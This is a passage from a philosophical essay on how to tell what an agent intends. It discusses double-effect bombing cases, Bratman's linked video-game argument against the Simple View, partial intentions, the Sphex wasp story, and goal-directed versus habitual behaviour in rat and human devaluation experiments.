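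Many people will find this hard to believe, and Delaney looks for a way to resist it. He suggests that some effects are so close to an agent's means that a rational agent can't intend one without intending the other. He borrows this idea of closeness from Philippa Foot, but gives it only qualified support because, he admits, nobody has managed to make it precise. Duff has a similar example, in which someone decapitates a woman called Pat to test a new guillotine and says that he didn't intend to kill her. We can hardly ask the repair question here, because we would have to imagine that the guillotine works and Pat survives.

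Pruss, in his discussion of stretch goals, defends the principle that if an action could possibly be fully successful without some effect, the agent doesn't intend that effect. Suppose explorers want to clear the mouth of a cave by blowing a man who is stuck there into single atoms. God could keep the man's soul attached to one of the atoms, so that he didn't die, and the cave would still be clear. Pruss reluctantly concludes that the explorers could intend to do this without intending to kill him. If we don't want intentions to depend on miracles, we have to consider only realistic ways the effect might fail to occur. But then we can't use the test to tell which of two realistically inseparable effects the agent was aiming at. Johnston's case is different, because people really can leave a city before a bomb falls on it.

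### An agent who is certain

Chan (2000), in *Intention and Responsibility in Double Effect Cases*, objects that Bratman's criteria for intention are too broad. He argues that a rational agent who is certain a side effect will occur meets the criteria for intending it. One criterion is that an intention rules out options, and an expected side effect might do the same. If Strategic Bomber is certain that the children will be dead by Tuesday night, he can't consistently plan to include them in a prisoner exchange on Wednesday, so their expected deaths constrain his plans much as an intention would. The deaths may also pose problems for him to solve, such as what to tell the newspapers.

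These problems, however, are about what to do once the children are dead, whereas Terror Bomber's problem is how to kill them. Strategic Bomber is certain that the children will die if he bombs the factory while they are next door. When he hears of a troop movement that would get them out, he can revise this belief without changing his plan. Terror Bomber's intention gives him a reason to oppose the troop movement. If the certainty turns out to be mistaken, as it does on Tuesday, only Terror Bomber changes course.

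Chan might reply that a perfectly certain agent never considers such moves, because he thinks nothing could save the children. The two pilots might then plan alike in many respects. But even a certain agent can receive unexpected news, such as a radio message, so we could still ask what each pilot would do if that happened.

Chan also thinks that the counterfactual test tells us what an agent desires in acting, not what he intends. Delaney argues that a direct intention to harm needn't involve a desire to harm in any ordinary sense. Terror Bomber may hate what he is doing and still follow the buses. If "desire" only means that he is moved to bring about the deaths, it is hard to distinguish from the guidance that Bratman attributes to an intention.

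A related objection doesn't depend on certainty. Strategic Bomber took the children into account, so if he was honest with himself, he was deciding about the whole raid, deaths included. If deciding on something means forming an intention to do it, he intends the deaths. Bratman called this argument the "Package Deal" and rejected it, and Delaney agrees with him. Peet, in *Contrastive Intentions*, explains that Bratman accepts that we decide about whole scenarios but denies that we always intend every part of them. We may leave out a part that conflicts with one of our standing policies, such as a policy against killing innocent people. Peet objects that policies can have exceptions. Someone may have a policy of wearing a seat belt and still drive without one in an emergency. Strategic Bomber may similarly have made an exception to his policy, in which case it would give him no reason to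 leave the deaths out of what he intends.

Peet proposes instead that we intend one thing *rather than* another. On this view, Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children rather than leave the factory standing, but he doesn't intend to kill them rather than let them live. This fits his conduct well, since he wouldn't call off the raid to save them but wouldn't pursue them either. An onlooker who asks only whether he would call off the raid learns about the first comparison but not the second, which the message about the buses tests.

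### Pilots with the same beliefs

Di Nucci complains that we don't know enough about what the pilots believe. Each may or may not think killing children would weaken the enemy, and may or may not think destroying munitions would. That makes sixteen combinations for the two pilots. In twelve of them, at least one pilot is using a method he doesn't expect to work. In one of the remaining four, both pilots think both methods would work. They then have the same goal and the same beliefs about how to achieve it, and Di Nucci asks where the difference in their intentions comes from. He compares them to Buridan's ass, which must choose between two equally good bales of hay.

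In another of the four combinations, each pilot believes that only his own method would work. This explains why they chose differently, but it also means that Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. Bratman similarly conceded that Strategic Bomber might well choose terror bombing if it were the only kind of bombing available to him.

Neither point weakens Bratman's distinction much. If intentions don't reduce to desires and beliefs, we should expect that two people with the same desires and beliefs can settle on different plans. Terror Bomber has to choose an hour when the school is full and Strategic Bomber doesn't, even if each might as easily have chosen the other's plan. What Strategic Bomber would intend if he had other beliefs or options is also a separate matter from what he intends now. Di Nucci allows that the three roles distinguish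 the pilots whatever they believe. They do so even if the munitions are in a cellar under the school, because Strategic Bomber then needs a bomb that will penetrate deep into the ground and Terror Bomber doesn't.

But Di Nucci's objection does raise a problem for an observer. Suppose Strategic Bomber thinks that destroying the machines and killing the children would each work, and he learns on the way that the machines are out of reach and the children have moved to another school. He might then decide to attack the children instead. We would see him follow the buses just as Terror Bomber does, even though the children's deaths had been only a side effect of his plan until then. To find out what he intended when he took off, we need a case where the children have gone but the machines are still in the factory, because otherwise he may be carrying out a new plan.

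### Several aims at once

A pilot can also have more than one aim in a single raid. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, stresses that a military aim doesn't exclude a further aim of destroying a population. This matters for the removal question because an agent with two aims may go ahead even if one is out of reach. Kamm therefore asks instead whether the absence of the effect would give the agent at least *some* reason not to act, or to switch to an act that does produce it. If so, the agent intended the effect, even if he had better reasons to carry on.

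It may be hard to know whether he had such a reason. Pruss considers how Alice could tell whether she is bombing the headquarters partly in order to kill the chief executive. She can ask whether she would still drop the bomb if he were elsewhere. If not, she very likely intends his death, but even if she would, his death may still contribute to her motives. Suppose the deaths of the military leaders are worth 10 to her and his death is worth 2, and that she acts if the total is greater than the downside for her. If the downside is 5, she would drop the bomb whether he was there or not. If it is 11, she would drop it only if he was there. So whether his absence would stop her depends on the size of the downside, although her motives stay the same. Pruss suggests asking whether his presence would make the difference at any size of downside, but he doubts that Alice could know.

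He thinks two other questions are easier for her to answer. Would she aim the bomb to kill the leaders but spare the executive if she could? Would she call an ambulance for him afterwards if she could? Answering yes to both is strong evidence that she doesn't intend his death, since she would be acting to prevent it. Answering no proves much less, because a callous pilot who didn't care whether he lived might not bother to aim differently or call anyone. Kamm makes the same point about hatred, which may make an attacker careless about harming people without making him aim to harm them.

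Kamm's own suggestion for finding evidence similarly avoids the problem of what an agent must give up to pursue an outcome. Suppose a state abandons a strategy that spares an ethnic group and adopts one that destroys part of it, though the new strategy is no more effective militarily. The military aim can't explain the switch. We could apply this to a pilot who chooses between two equally valuable and equally well-defended factories in each of six pairs, where one factory in each pair is beside a school. Even a small wish to kill the children would decide his choice. If he chose at random, the probability that he would pick the factory beside the school all six times would be only 1 in 64. We would still have to make sure that the factories beside schools weren't, say, easier to find from the air.

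### Deaths that are only a condition

Kamm also describes a case where the removal question gives the wrong answer even though there is only one aim. Attackers want to bomb a military facility, and the bombing will also kill civilians. The local community will be too busy grieving to rebuild the facility quickly. Bombing it would be pointless if it could be rebuilt quickly, so the attackers would call off the raid if it wouldn't kill civilians. The removal question therefore suggests that they intend the deaths, but Kamm thinks they bomb *because* the deaths will occur, not *in order that* they occur. Similarly, the man who likes company gives his dinners because his guests will wash up, but not in order to get the dishes clean.

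Kamm tells the two apart by asking what the attackers would do if they destroyed the facility and then found that the civilians had survived. If they had intended the deaths, she says, they would do something more to ensure them, provided it was easy, free of risk and undetectable. If they wouldn't, the deaths were only a condition of their bombing. This is a repair question without the effort and risk of repair, so it covers an agent who cares about an outcome but not enough to go to any trouble over it, such as Anscombe's man who is glad to help with a poisoning if he need only keep pumping. The redundancy question also supports Kamm, since the attackers would still have to bomb the facility if the civilians were certain to die anyway.

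Tully reports that Di Nucci rejects the distinction between "because of" and "in order to". Kamm's test is also open to doubt. An attacker may have intended the deaths from the start, as a means of preventing the rebuilding, and still be unwilling to shoot the survivors. He might be able to kill people from the air but not face to face. The extra killing could be easy, safe and secret and still repel him, so his refusal wouldn't prove that he never intended the deaths.

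If the attackers go after the survivors, that doesn't prove they aimed at the deaths from the start either. They may have regarded the deaths as a mere condition when they took off, and decided to bring them about only when they saw people coming out with shovels to rebuild. It would help to know whether, before the raid, they chose an hour when the streets around the facility would be full.

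## A player of two linked video games

Terror Bomber follows the buses because he intends to kill the children. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) described a video game player who corrects his aim just as carefully but, Bratman argued, doesn't intend to hit either target.

### One game, two games, linked games

In the first version of the case, a man plays a video game in which he has to guide a "missile" into a target. He is skilled at such games, but this one is difficult and he doubts he will succeed. He watches the target, adjusts his aim and hits it in the way he was trying to. Bratman thinks he hits it intentionally. He wanted to hit it, his success depended on his skill, and he stopped trying because he saw that he had hit it. So far we can also say that he intended to hit it, since he can intend to do so while doubting he will succeed.

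In the second version, the man is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, because failing at one thing doesn't make success at another any less intentional. And if he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, because he tried equally hard, with equal skill and equally little confidence, and people can intend things they fail to do.

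In the third version, the man knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He gets a reward for hitting either one, but if he is about to hit both at the same time, the machines shut down. He plays both games anyway, because he thinks the better chance of hitting one target outweighs the risk of a shutdown. He again hits target 1 through his own skill.

It makes sense for him to play both games. Suppose he has a 30% chance of hitting each target, and one attempt doesn't affect the other. If he plays one game, his chance of a reward is 30%. If he plays both, it is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, even on the pessimistic assumption that two good shots always shut down the machines. On that assumption, the second game helps only if his chance at each target is less than a half, so it matters that the games are difficult.

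### The argument against the Simple View

Bratman argues against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that to do something intentionally, a person must intend to do it. He combines this view with his demand that a rational person's intentions be consistent, meaning that the person could carry them all out together if his beliefs were true.

1. In the third version, the player hits target 1 intentionally.
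2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is the same, so he also intends to hit target 2.
4. He knows that he can't hit both, so these two intentions are inconsistent given his beliefs, and he is irrational to have them.
5. But playing both games is perfectly reasonable, so he need not be irrational.

The Simple View must therefore be false. Since the player has no more reason to intend one hit than the other, Bratman concludes that he intends neither. That conclusion assumes the player is rational. A muddled player might have both intentions and move his hands in exactly the same way.

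A quicker argument against the Simple View assumes that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. Davidson's carbon copier would then be a counterexample, since he makes ten copies intentionally while doubting that he is making them. But Bratman didn't think intention requires so much belief. He might intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home, knowing that he may well forget once he is on his bike. The demand for consistency is weaker, and so harder for a defender of the Simple View to reject, because it requires only that his other beliefs don't rule out his stopping there.

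A defender might say that the demand applies only to intentions for the future. Bratman replies that the player could have planned that morning to play both games, and his intentions would still be part of his plan for the day when he sat down to play. A defender might also say that the inconsistency is worth accepting because intending to hit both targets is the best way to win the reward. Bratman answers that the player needs to *try* to hit each target, which he can do without intending to hit it.

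### Hitting "one of the two"

The first step of the argument is also open to challenge. Perhaps all the player does intentionally is hit one target or the other. The Simple View would then require only an intention to hit one or the other, which is consistent.

Bratman accepts this description of some similar cases. Suppose a man faces a single target with its number on the back. He knows that he will get a reward whether it is target 1 or target 2, and he hits it. He has intentionally hit one of the two, but he hasn't intentionally hit target 1. The same is true of someone with one gun who can only shoot in the general direction of a pair of targets. It may even be true of a player who aims at each target separately, if the machine signals only that he has hit one of them, not which one.

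The player of the linked games, by contrast, wants to hit target 1 and adjusts his aim at it by watching only that target. His attempt ends when he sees that he has hit target 1, not just that he has hit something. Hitting target 2 would also have ended it, but he didn't hit target 2. This reply seems convincing to me because if the first missile drifts left, the player moves the first control to the right, and he couldn't work out which hand to move from the general aim of hitting one of the two targets.

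### What Bratman puts in place of the missing intention

On Bratman's account, the player hits target 1 intentionally because he wants to hit it and for that reason intends to *try* to hit it. We can call this want a guiding desire because it directs his corrections towards that target. He has another guiding desire for target 2, and the two desires can conflict without making him irrational.

Bratman suggests a rough sufficient condition for doing something intentionally. The person wants to do it and therefore intends to try, does it in the course of carrying out that intention, and does it in the way he was trying to, with his success depending appropriately on his skill. The player meets this condition for target 1 without intending to hit it. Bratman leaves open exactly what the player intends, which might be to try to hit each target, to hit each one if he can, or to hit one of the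 two.

Bratman uses the term "motivational potential" for the gap between what someone intends and what he may do intentionally as a result. Doing A is in the motivational potential of an intention to do B if, given his desires and beliefs, the agent could do A intentionally in the course of carrying out that intention. Bratman admits that the term is a placeholder. It lets him say that an intention to try can lead to an intentional hit, but explaining why would require a full list of conditions like the one above.

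The gap also appears in cases that don't involve inconsistency. A marathon runner knows that the race will wear down his shoes, which are a family heirloom, and he thinks about this as he runs. Bratman would say that he wears them down intentionally but doesn't intend to, just as Strategic Bomber doesn't intend to kill the children. A skilled basketball player knows that his jump shot involves stopping on his recently injured left foot. He may stop on it intentionally even if he intends only to shoot. Bratman thinks we classify so much as intentional because we want to hold people responsible for it. To explain how people reason and plan, we need a narrower notion of what they intend.

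He considered a simpler alternative from the philosopher Paul Grice, in which the player *wills* each hit, and an intention is a willing plus the belief that one will succeed as a result. The player lacks that belief, so he has no intentions to make consistent. But this brings back the belief requirement that the forgetful cyclist doesn't meet. Requiring only a belief that success is more likely than not wouldn't help either. Someone might give himself a 60% chance of doing each of two unrelated things, and so intend each, but his chance of doing both would be only 36%. He could then rationally intend each but not both together, which would make it hard to build plans out of such intentions.

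### What the player's corrections show

The player has a fallback policy for each hit. He leaves each missile's control alone while the missile is on course and moves his hand when it drifts. The fallback test therefore implies that each hit is one of his goals. That seems right, since he can have two goals even if he can't achieve both.

It would be a mistake to also infer that he intends each hit. Two players with the same skills could sit at identical pairs of linked machines, where only one of them has read a notice explaining the link. The player who hasn't read it may well intend to hit both targets, as in the version where the games are independent. Up to the first hit, the two could make the same corrections at the same moments. If Bratman is right, their intentions differ only because one of them knows about the link, and watching them correct drifting missiles, however many times,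 wouldn't reveal that difference.

The redundancy question doesn't distinguish the two players either. If the arcade's owner guaranteed that the first missile would hit its target, both players could let go of that control. This would show that they had been moving the control to hit the target, but not whether they had intended to hit it.

Bratman anticipated an objection based on Anscombe's remark that trying to get something is the primitive sign of wanting it. If trying to hit target 1 is an even clearer sign of intending to hit it, the word "intend" may seem to add nothing. He replied that an intention not only guides present conduct but also rules out plans that the agent knows are incompatible with it, as Terror Bomber's intention rules out moving the troops. The player keeps aiming at target 2, although he knows that hitting it would prevent him from hitting target 1. People who notice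 that their intentions conflict generally try to revise them, but he feels no need to. An onlooker can use this as evidence only if they know that the player has read the notice.

In a footnote about the marathon, Bratman similarly noted that the runner might track the wear on his shoes to judge how far he has run, and still not intend to wear them down. He concluded that this kind of guidance doesn't ensure an intention, though he thought its absence indicates that there isn't one. The video games are a harder case for the fallback test because the player works hard for each hit, while the runner only monitors the wear without trying to cause it.

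### Defending the Simple View

Hugh McCann and Frederick Adams are among the few philosophers who have defended the Simple View. If the Simple View is right and the player hits target 1 intentionally, he intends to hit target 1 and, by symmetry, target 2. The obvious way to avoid calling him irrational is to deny that these intentions must be consistent.

Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, sets out three arguments for this. One starts from the Simple View itself: if the player would hit either target intentionally, and rationally so, then he must rationally intend each hit. Another is that trying to do something implies intending to do it, so if he can rationally try to hit each target, he can rationally intend to. The third is that to intend something just is to have it as a settled object of pursuit, as the player has each hit. (McCann's 1991 paper on the subject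 is called *Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints*.)

The first argument won't persuade anyone who doubts the Simple View. The second depends on whether an intention to try is really different from an intention to succeed. In his lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Richard Holton describes the player as endeavouring to hit both targets, and then asks whether endeavourings are really distinct from intentions. The two certainly differ when someone with no wish to lift a weight tries to lift it only to please the doctor who asked him to. But the player does want to hit what he is aiming at, so it is less obvious that he intends only to try.

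I think the third argument shows that the dispute is about what "intention" means. Everyone can agree that the player pursues each hit and that neither pursuit rules out the other. If an intention is a settled pursuit, he has two intentions, and the fallback test is good evidence for both. But we could then infer much less about a person's other plans from one of their intentions. If an intention is a state that rules out incompatible options, he has neither intention, and an onlooker needs more than his corrections to find out what he intends.

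Later critics asked why consistency should matter. Niko Kolodny suggested that it might be mere "psychic tidiness", and Bratman later credited McCann with an early version of this challenge. Bratman answers that being a planner is useful, but that this isn't enough to explain why someone should be consistent in a particular case. He adds that the norms of planning track conditions of a planner's self-governance. This answer gives the player little reason to change his strategy, since on Bratman's view the player was never inconsistent. In *Simply, false* (2009), Di Nucci examined five objections to the video-game case, including McCann's and Adams's, and argued that none works.

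Núñez offers those who disagree a weaker norm of consistency, based on an exception to the rule that someone who intends an end must intend the necessary means. In John Broome's example, a traveller has to wake at six to fly to Venice, but he needn't intend to, because the neighbour's donkey wakes him at six every morning. The rule should therefore cover only means that he believes he has to *intend*. Similarly, Núñez suggests, two incompatible ends needn't be a problem unless the agent believes that *intending* one would prevent the other. The player doesn't believe this, because he may well miss. If target 1 were so easy that he was sure to hit it once he intended to, intending to hit both targets would be irrational, since he would be sabotaging his own attempt at target 2.

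This norm gives a sensible result for both versions of the game, but it is too weak to replace Bratman's. Suppose a very forgetful man intends to have lunch with one friend in London and with another in Edinburgh at the same hour. He knows that he often misses appointments, so he doesn't believe that intending to go to one lunch will keep him from the other. Núñez's norm allows him to intend both, but he seems to have planned his day badly. (Núñez doesn't claim that the weaker norm should replace the stronger one, only that people who reject the stronger one can still accept it.)

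### Holton's partial intentions

Holton takes a position between Bratman and the defenders of the Simple View. His own example, which Archer examines in detail in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, is a man with badly overdue library books. The man could return the books on his way home from a seminar, but he knows he is likely to cycle straight past the library. He could also renew them online that evening, but he would need his laptop. He packs both the books and the laptop.

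It isn't irrational for him to have both plans, although he can't carry out both. But while he has them, it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind. Archer argues that two ordinary intentions would explain why he has to take both items, but not why he can have both plans without being irrational. A single intention to return or renew the books would explain why he can have both plans, but he could carry it out with only one of the items. Archer thinks that adding a conditional intention to renew the books if he fails to return them doesn't help, because it is logically equivalent to an intention to return or renew them. He seems to me to dismiss the conditional intention too quickly. If a conditional intention is a commitment to a contingency plan, as Ludwig holds, the man has to pack the laptop now because he couldn't carry out the plan without it.

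Holton proposes that the player has two partial intentions. An intention is partial if the agent has it as a means to some end and also has at least one alternative intention for achieving that end. Holton compares this with partial belief. Someone can be 45% confident that it will rain and 55% confident that it won't, even though only one can be true. Similarly, a person can rationally have partial intentions that can't all be achieved together. On this account, the player partially intends to hit each target as a way of winning the reward, and he is not irrational.

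Archer objects that this definition only describes the cases that an account of partial intentions should explain. The comparison with belief is also weaker than it looks. A person can be unsure that she will get a promotion without having a second attitude towards not getting it, which she may never have considered. But the man with the library books needs two intentions, each with its own preparations. Archer thinks ordinary intentions to try can explain the case, which is close to what Bratman says about the player.

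If Holton is right, the player's corrections are evidence of a partial intention, though they don't show that it is partial. An onlooker who could see only the player's left hand might reasonably conclude that he fully intended to hit target 1, because on Holton's definition, whether the intention is full or partial depends on what he is doing with his right hand.

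## Trained rats and digger wasps

An onlooker can ask the player of the linked games whether he has read the notice, but can't ask a wasp or a rat what it knows. Anscombe was content to judge a stalking cat by its movements. Biologists and psychologists have wanted a stricter method, and have usually looked for one by interfering with what the animal is doing.

The most famous interference of this kind involves a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it on the threshold while she goes inside, apparently to check the burrow. Then she comes out and pulls the cricket in as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to check again. In the popular version of the story, she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight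 in.

Her behaviour looks like a fallback policy, since she fetches the cricket back only when it is no longer on the threshold. But philosophers and cognitive scientists usually tell the story to show that she has no purpose. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and Daniel Dennett used the story for about thirty years, partly to ask whether people might be sphexish too.

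### What the wasps did

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who devised the experiment and published it in 1879, repeated it forty times on one wasp. He then tried it on another colony of the same species, where the wasps dragged their crickets straight in after a few trials. The next day, at a third site, the wasps repeated the inspection every time. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp over several days by moving her grasshopper. She stopped making the extra inspection after four or five moves on two of the days and after seven on the last.

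A popular biology book of 1931 reported the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. The engineer Dean Wooldridge, who seems to have taken the story from that book in 1963, left out the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name. Most cognitive scientists then relied on Wooldridge's account.

Jane Brockmann published a much more systematic test in 1985. She placed the prey of 31 wasps at fifteen positions in random order, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, but almost as many, ten, pulled the prey straight in at some point. Five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

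Keijzer offers two hypotheses about why people kept repeating the story anyway. The first is that it suits both those who think insects lack real minds and those who think human minds are mechanisms too. The second is that it may appeal to a basic tendency to distinguish agents from mere things. In one experiment he cites, moving shapes stopped looking alive to people who could start the display themselves, and Fabre seems to control the wasp in a similar way.

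### Why a wasp might check again

Even a wasp that repeats her inspection forty times may have a stocked burrow as her goal. A person who locks her front door and tries the handle will try it again after going back in for her keys, and few people would call that mindless. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some digger wasps use the visit to turn round, so they come out head first, ready to grab the prey. These wasps have to learn a new way of turning before they can skip the visit.

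These accounts explain why wasps have the routine, but not what an individual wasp is aiming at. The same distinction applies to Wright's plankton. Moving the cricket the same way forty times provides little evidence of the wasp's aim, just as forty slips of the same lace provide little evidence in that case.

Other disturbances are more informative. One of Teschner's wasps had her burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times while she was turning to grab it. The seventh time, she seized it by the middle, dragged it above the entrance, and braked it with her legs while she turned. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that looks after several nests at once. By changing the number of caterpillars in an artificial plaster nest, they found that the wasp checked the food and the larva during an inspection and adjusted what she brought, sometimes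 into the next day. Yet wasps of this species could repeat the routine at the entrance up to twenty times. An animal can evidently adapt how it carries out a task as a whole even if it performs one small step rigidly.

I think the plaster nest is decent evidence that the wasp's behaviour is directed at a well-fed larva. But we don't know whether she would stop if a well-fed larva lost its value for her. An experimenter can easily make food lose its value for a rat, but it is hard to imagine how anyone could do the same with a wasp and her larva.

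### Two tests for a lever press

A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets. It may press in order to get the food, or food may have followed pressing so often that the sight of the lever now triggers it. Since the work of the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues, researchers have used two criteria to tell these possibilities apart. Pressing is goal-directed only if it depends on both the link between the press and the food and the food's current value to the rat. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a standard experiment for each criterion.

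The experiment on the link is called contingency degradation. Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenter starts delivering the same pellets whether it presses or not. Suppose pressing had raised the chance of a pellet in any given second from 0 to 10%. In the notation for fallback policies, p was 0 and q was 0.1. If free pellets now arrive with a 10% chance each second and pressing doesn't raise that chance, p and q are equal and the rat has no reason to press. Rats do press less under these conditions. This is close to the redundancy question, except that the food isn't certain to arrive, only as likely without the press as with it.

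Adams and Dickinson reported the experiment on value, known as outcome devaluation, in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, without any lever pressing, they paired eating the pellets with an illness, so that the rats came to dislike them. Finally they gave the rats the lever again, but it delivered nothing. The illness had reduced the rats' pressing.

The final stage must omit the pellets because the rat could otherwise learn from new experience that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Without them, the rat can only combine two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that the pellets are no longer worth having. If the lever merely triggered the press, the illness should make no difference, because the rat never became ill after pressing.

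The earlier formula for when acting is worthwhile gives the same result. The rat should press when V(q − p) is greater than c, where V is the value of a pellet, q − p is how much a press raises the chance of getting one, and c is the effort of pressing. If c is 1 and a press raises the chance by 0.1, pressing is worthwhile only while V is above 10. An illness that brings V below 10 should stop the rat even if it has every reason to think the lever still works.

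But the rat might avoid the lever because the whole box reminds it of the pellets. To test this, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for a sugar solution, then let it eat its fill of one of the two foods. The rat then favours the action that earned the other food, which a general distaste for the box can't explain. The lever might still remind it of pellets and the chain of sugar, so some experimenters have used a single pole that the rat pushes left for one food and right for the other.

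### When pressing becomes a habit

Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training went on pressing after the illness. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* distinguishes a goal-directed action, which an animal performs with a representation of the goal in memory, from a habit, which it performs without one but which may still get it to the goal. Someone watching the trained rats before the illness would see no sign of this difference.

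Dickinson argued that rats form habits when they no longer notice that pressing more brings more food, not because of the amount of training as such. A rat that always presses at the same rapid rate never slows down for long enough to find that it gets less food. He pointed out that rats also form habits quickly if their rate of pressing makes little difference to how much they get, as when a pellet becomes available every ten seconds on average and is delivered at the next press. A rat that presses at random about once a second will get about 5.5 pellets a minute, and one that presses twice as fast only about 5.7. If the lever instead delivered a pellet after every tenth press, pressing twice as fast would bring twice as many.

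This explanation also fits the finding that animals with a choice of actions tend to stay goal-directed. A rat that divides its time between a lever and a chain keeps finding out what happens when it isn't pressing the lever. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that extensive training did not produce habits in many experiments, including a classic one with two actions and two foods.

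A failure to respond to devaluation doesn't always indicate a habit, either. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats responded to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 31, which is the usual pattern. However, rats with only two or eight sessions also failed to respond. They probably hadn't yet learned what the lever was for, since it would be odd if rats formed a habit in two sessions, lost it and then formed it again. The rats with 31 sessions, by contrast, reliably picked out the lever they knew from an unfamiliar one.

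### Five attempts with people

Tricomi and colleagues (2009) reported that people form habits in the same way. After three days of pressing buttons for snacks, participants kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, whereas those with one day of training pressed less. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) failed in five attempts to produce habits by long training.

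Their first experiment used a fallback policy. Seventy-four students in Cambridge wore electrodes on both wrists. A white square on the left of a screen meant a shock to the left wrist unless they pressed the left pedal in time, and a square on the right meant the same for the right wrist and pedal. A square in the centre meant they were safe and didn't need to respond. One group of 36 had two trials with each square, and the other 38 students had 33. The experimenters then disconnected one wrist and told the students so. On average, responses to the square for that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and the extra practice made no significant difference. A second experiment, with 72 people, used unpleasant noises instead of shocks and up to 96 trials per signal. It didn't show habits growing steadily with practice either. In a third, 43 people played for coins, some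 of which lost their value in a "stock market crash". They responded to the crash about equally well whether they had seen a signal 32 or 160 times.

The last two experiments, in New York and Amsterdam, followed Tricomi's procedure closely. The table shows the change in presses per second from the end of training to the test, which participants took after eating as much as they wanted of one snack.

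| Group | People | Average presses in training | Change for the other snack | Change for the snack they had eaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, one day | 33 | 1,897 | +0.42 | −0.24 |
| New York, three days | 31 | 8,642 | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| Amsterdam, one day | 24 | 2,105 | +0.31 | −1.1 |
| Amsterdam, three days | 27 | 11,407 | −0.26 | −1.65 |

If practice produced habits, the gap between the two snacks should be smaller after three days. In New York it grew from 0.66 to 0.84 presses per second, and in Amsterdam it barely changed, from 1.41 to 1.39. In both cities, the data were almost four times as likely if practice didn't affect the gap as if it did, which is only moderate evidence of no effect.

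People may still form habits, despite these results. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days on average to form, so three days may be far too few. Tricomi's participants also lay in a noisy scanner, which may have made it harder for them to keep their goals in view. And healthy people may form habits but easily override them when they remember what they want. If so, a compulsive patient who keeps pressing may have unusually weak control rather than unusually strong habits.

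Later replications also found no effect of longer training. Some researchers suggested that people's behavior becomes about as habitual as it will get after only a little practice. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues instead that the apparent habits arise because the snacks never properly lose their value. Experimenters can't make participants eat M&Ms until they are sick of them, and participants may be unsure what the task is for. Its experiment therefore used money instead of food.

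### A shoe on its way to the bin

The rats suggest another question to ask about a fallback policy: would the agent still act to restore the outcome if the outcome lost its value? Suppose the mother sees a lace come undone on a shoe that her daughter is about to throw away. If she leaves it, her earlier repairs probably weren't just a habit of grabbing loose laces. If she ties it, we should suspect that they were. (She may, of course, be worried that the child will trip on the way to the bin.)

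We can use the same question to separate rival goals if we change the value of only one outcome at a time. For example, on a morning when the mother has nowhere to go, leaving on time loses its value but a tied shoe doesn't.

The Cambridge experiment with electrodes is closer to a test of redundancy than of devaluation, although de Wit and colleagues describe it as devaluation. A student whose wrist electrode has been disconnected wants to avoid a shock as much as ever, but she is now certain to avoid it without pressing the pedal. In the notation for fallback policies, p has risen to 1 and V hasn't changed. The rats' illness changed V but not p or q.

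A standby generator fails the new test. If the hospital moves out and leaves the generator connected, it will still start at the next power cut, even though nobody needs the power. A thermostat will likewise heat an empty house. Their behaviour doesn't depend on whether the outcome is worth anything. They may still have goals in the sense of Nagel or Braithwaite, for whom persistence and plasticity were the main marks of a goal. The fallback test on its own can't distinguish an agent that values an outcome from one that restores it automatically, because both will repair it for as long as it is worth having.

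An agent may also fail because it doesn't know that the outcome has lost its value. Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found that rats learn the changed value of a food largely by eating it, a process they called incentive learning. Until a rat has tried the pellets when it isn't hungry, it may therefore press for them in that state even though it wouldn't eat them. People can find out much faster. The players in the coin experiment only had to see on a screen which coins had become worthless.

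### Plans, beliefs and desires

A rat can pass both tests without having a plan in Bratman's sense. It has to respond to what pressing the lever brings and how much that is worth, but it needn't have decided to press before it saw the lever, or have ruled out anything else in order to press. A planner might even do worse than the rat on the devaluation test. The woman who decides in March to visit her sister in June may find the idea much less appealing by May, but she goes anyway because she made up her mind and sees no special reason to reconsider. An experimenter who looked only for a prompt response to the loss of value could mistake her resolve for a habit.

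Whether the rat has beliefs and desires is more controversial. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued in 1990 that it has both. They took the contingency test to show that the rat's pressing depends on a belief that pressing brings food, and the devaluation test to show that it depends on a desire for the food.

They didn't extend this to everything an animal does to get food. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food cup moved in the same direction as the chicks at twice their speed. A chick that ran a metre towards the cup ended up a metre further from it, and one that walked a metre away ended up a metre closer. The chicks mostly kept running towards it. They seem persistent, but their running doesn't depend on whether it gets them closer to the food.

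Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff disputed these criteria. One can doubt that the chicks fail because they lack a belief. They may believe that running towards food gets them to it, and be slow to give this up because it is true everywhere except in Hershberger's apparatus. People also hold on to beliefs despite contrary evidence.

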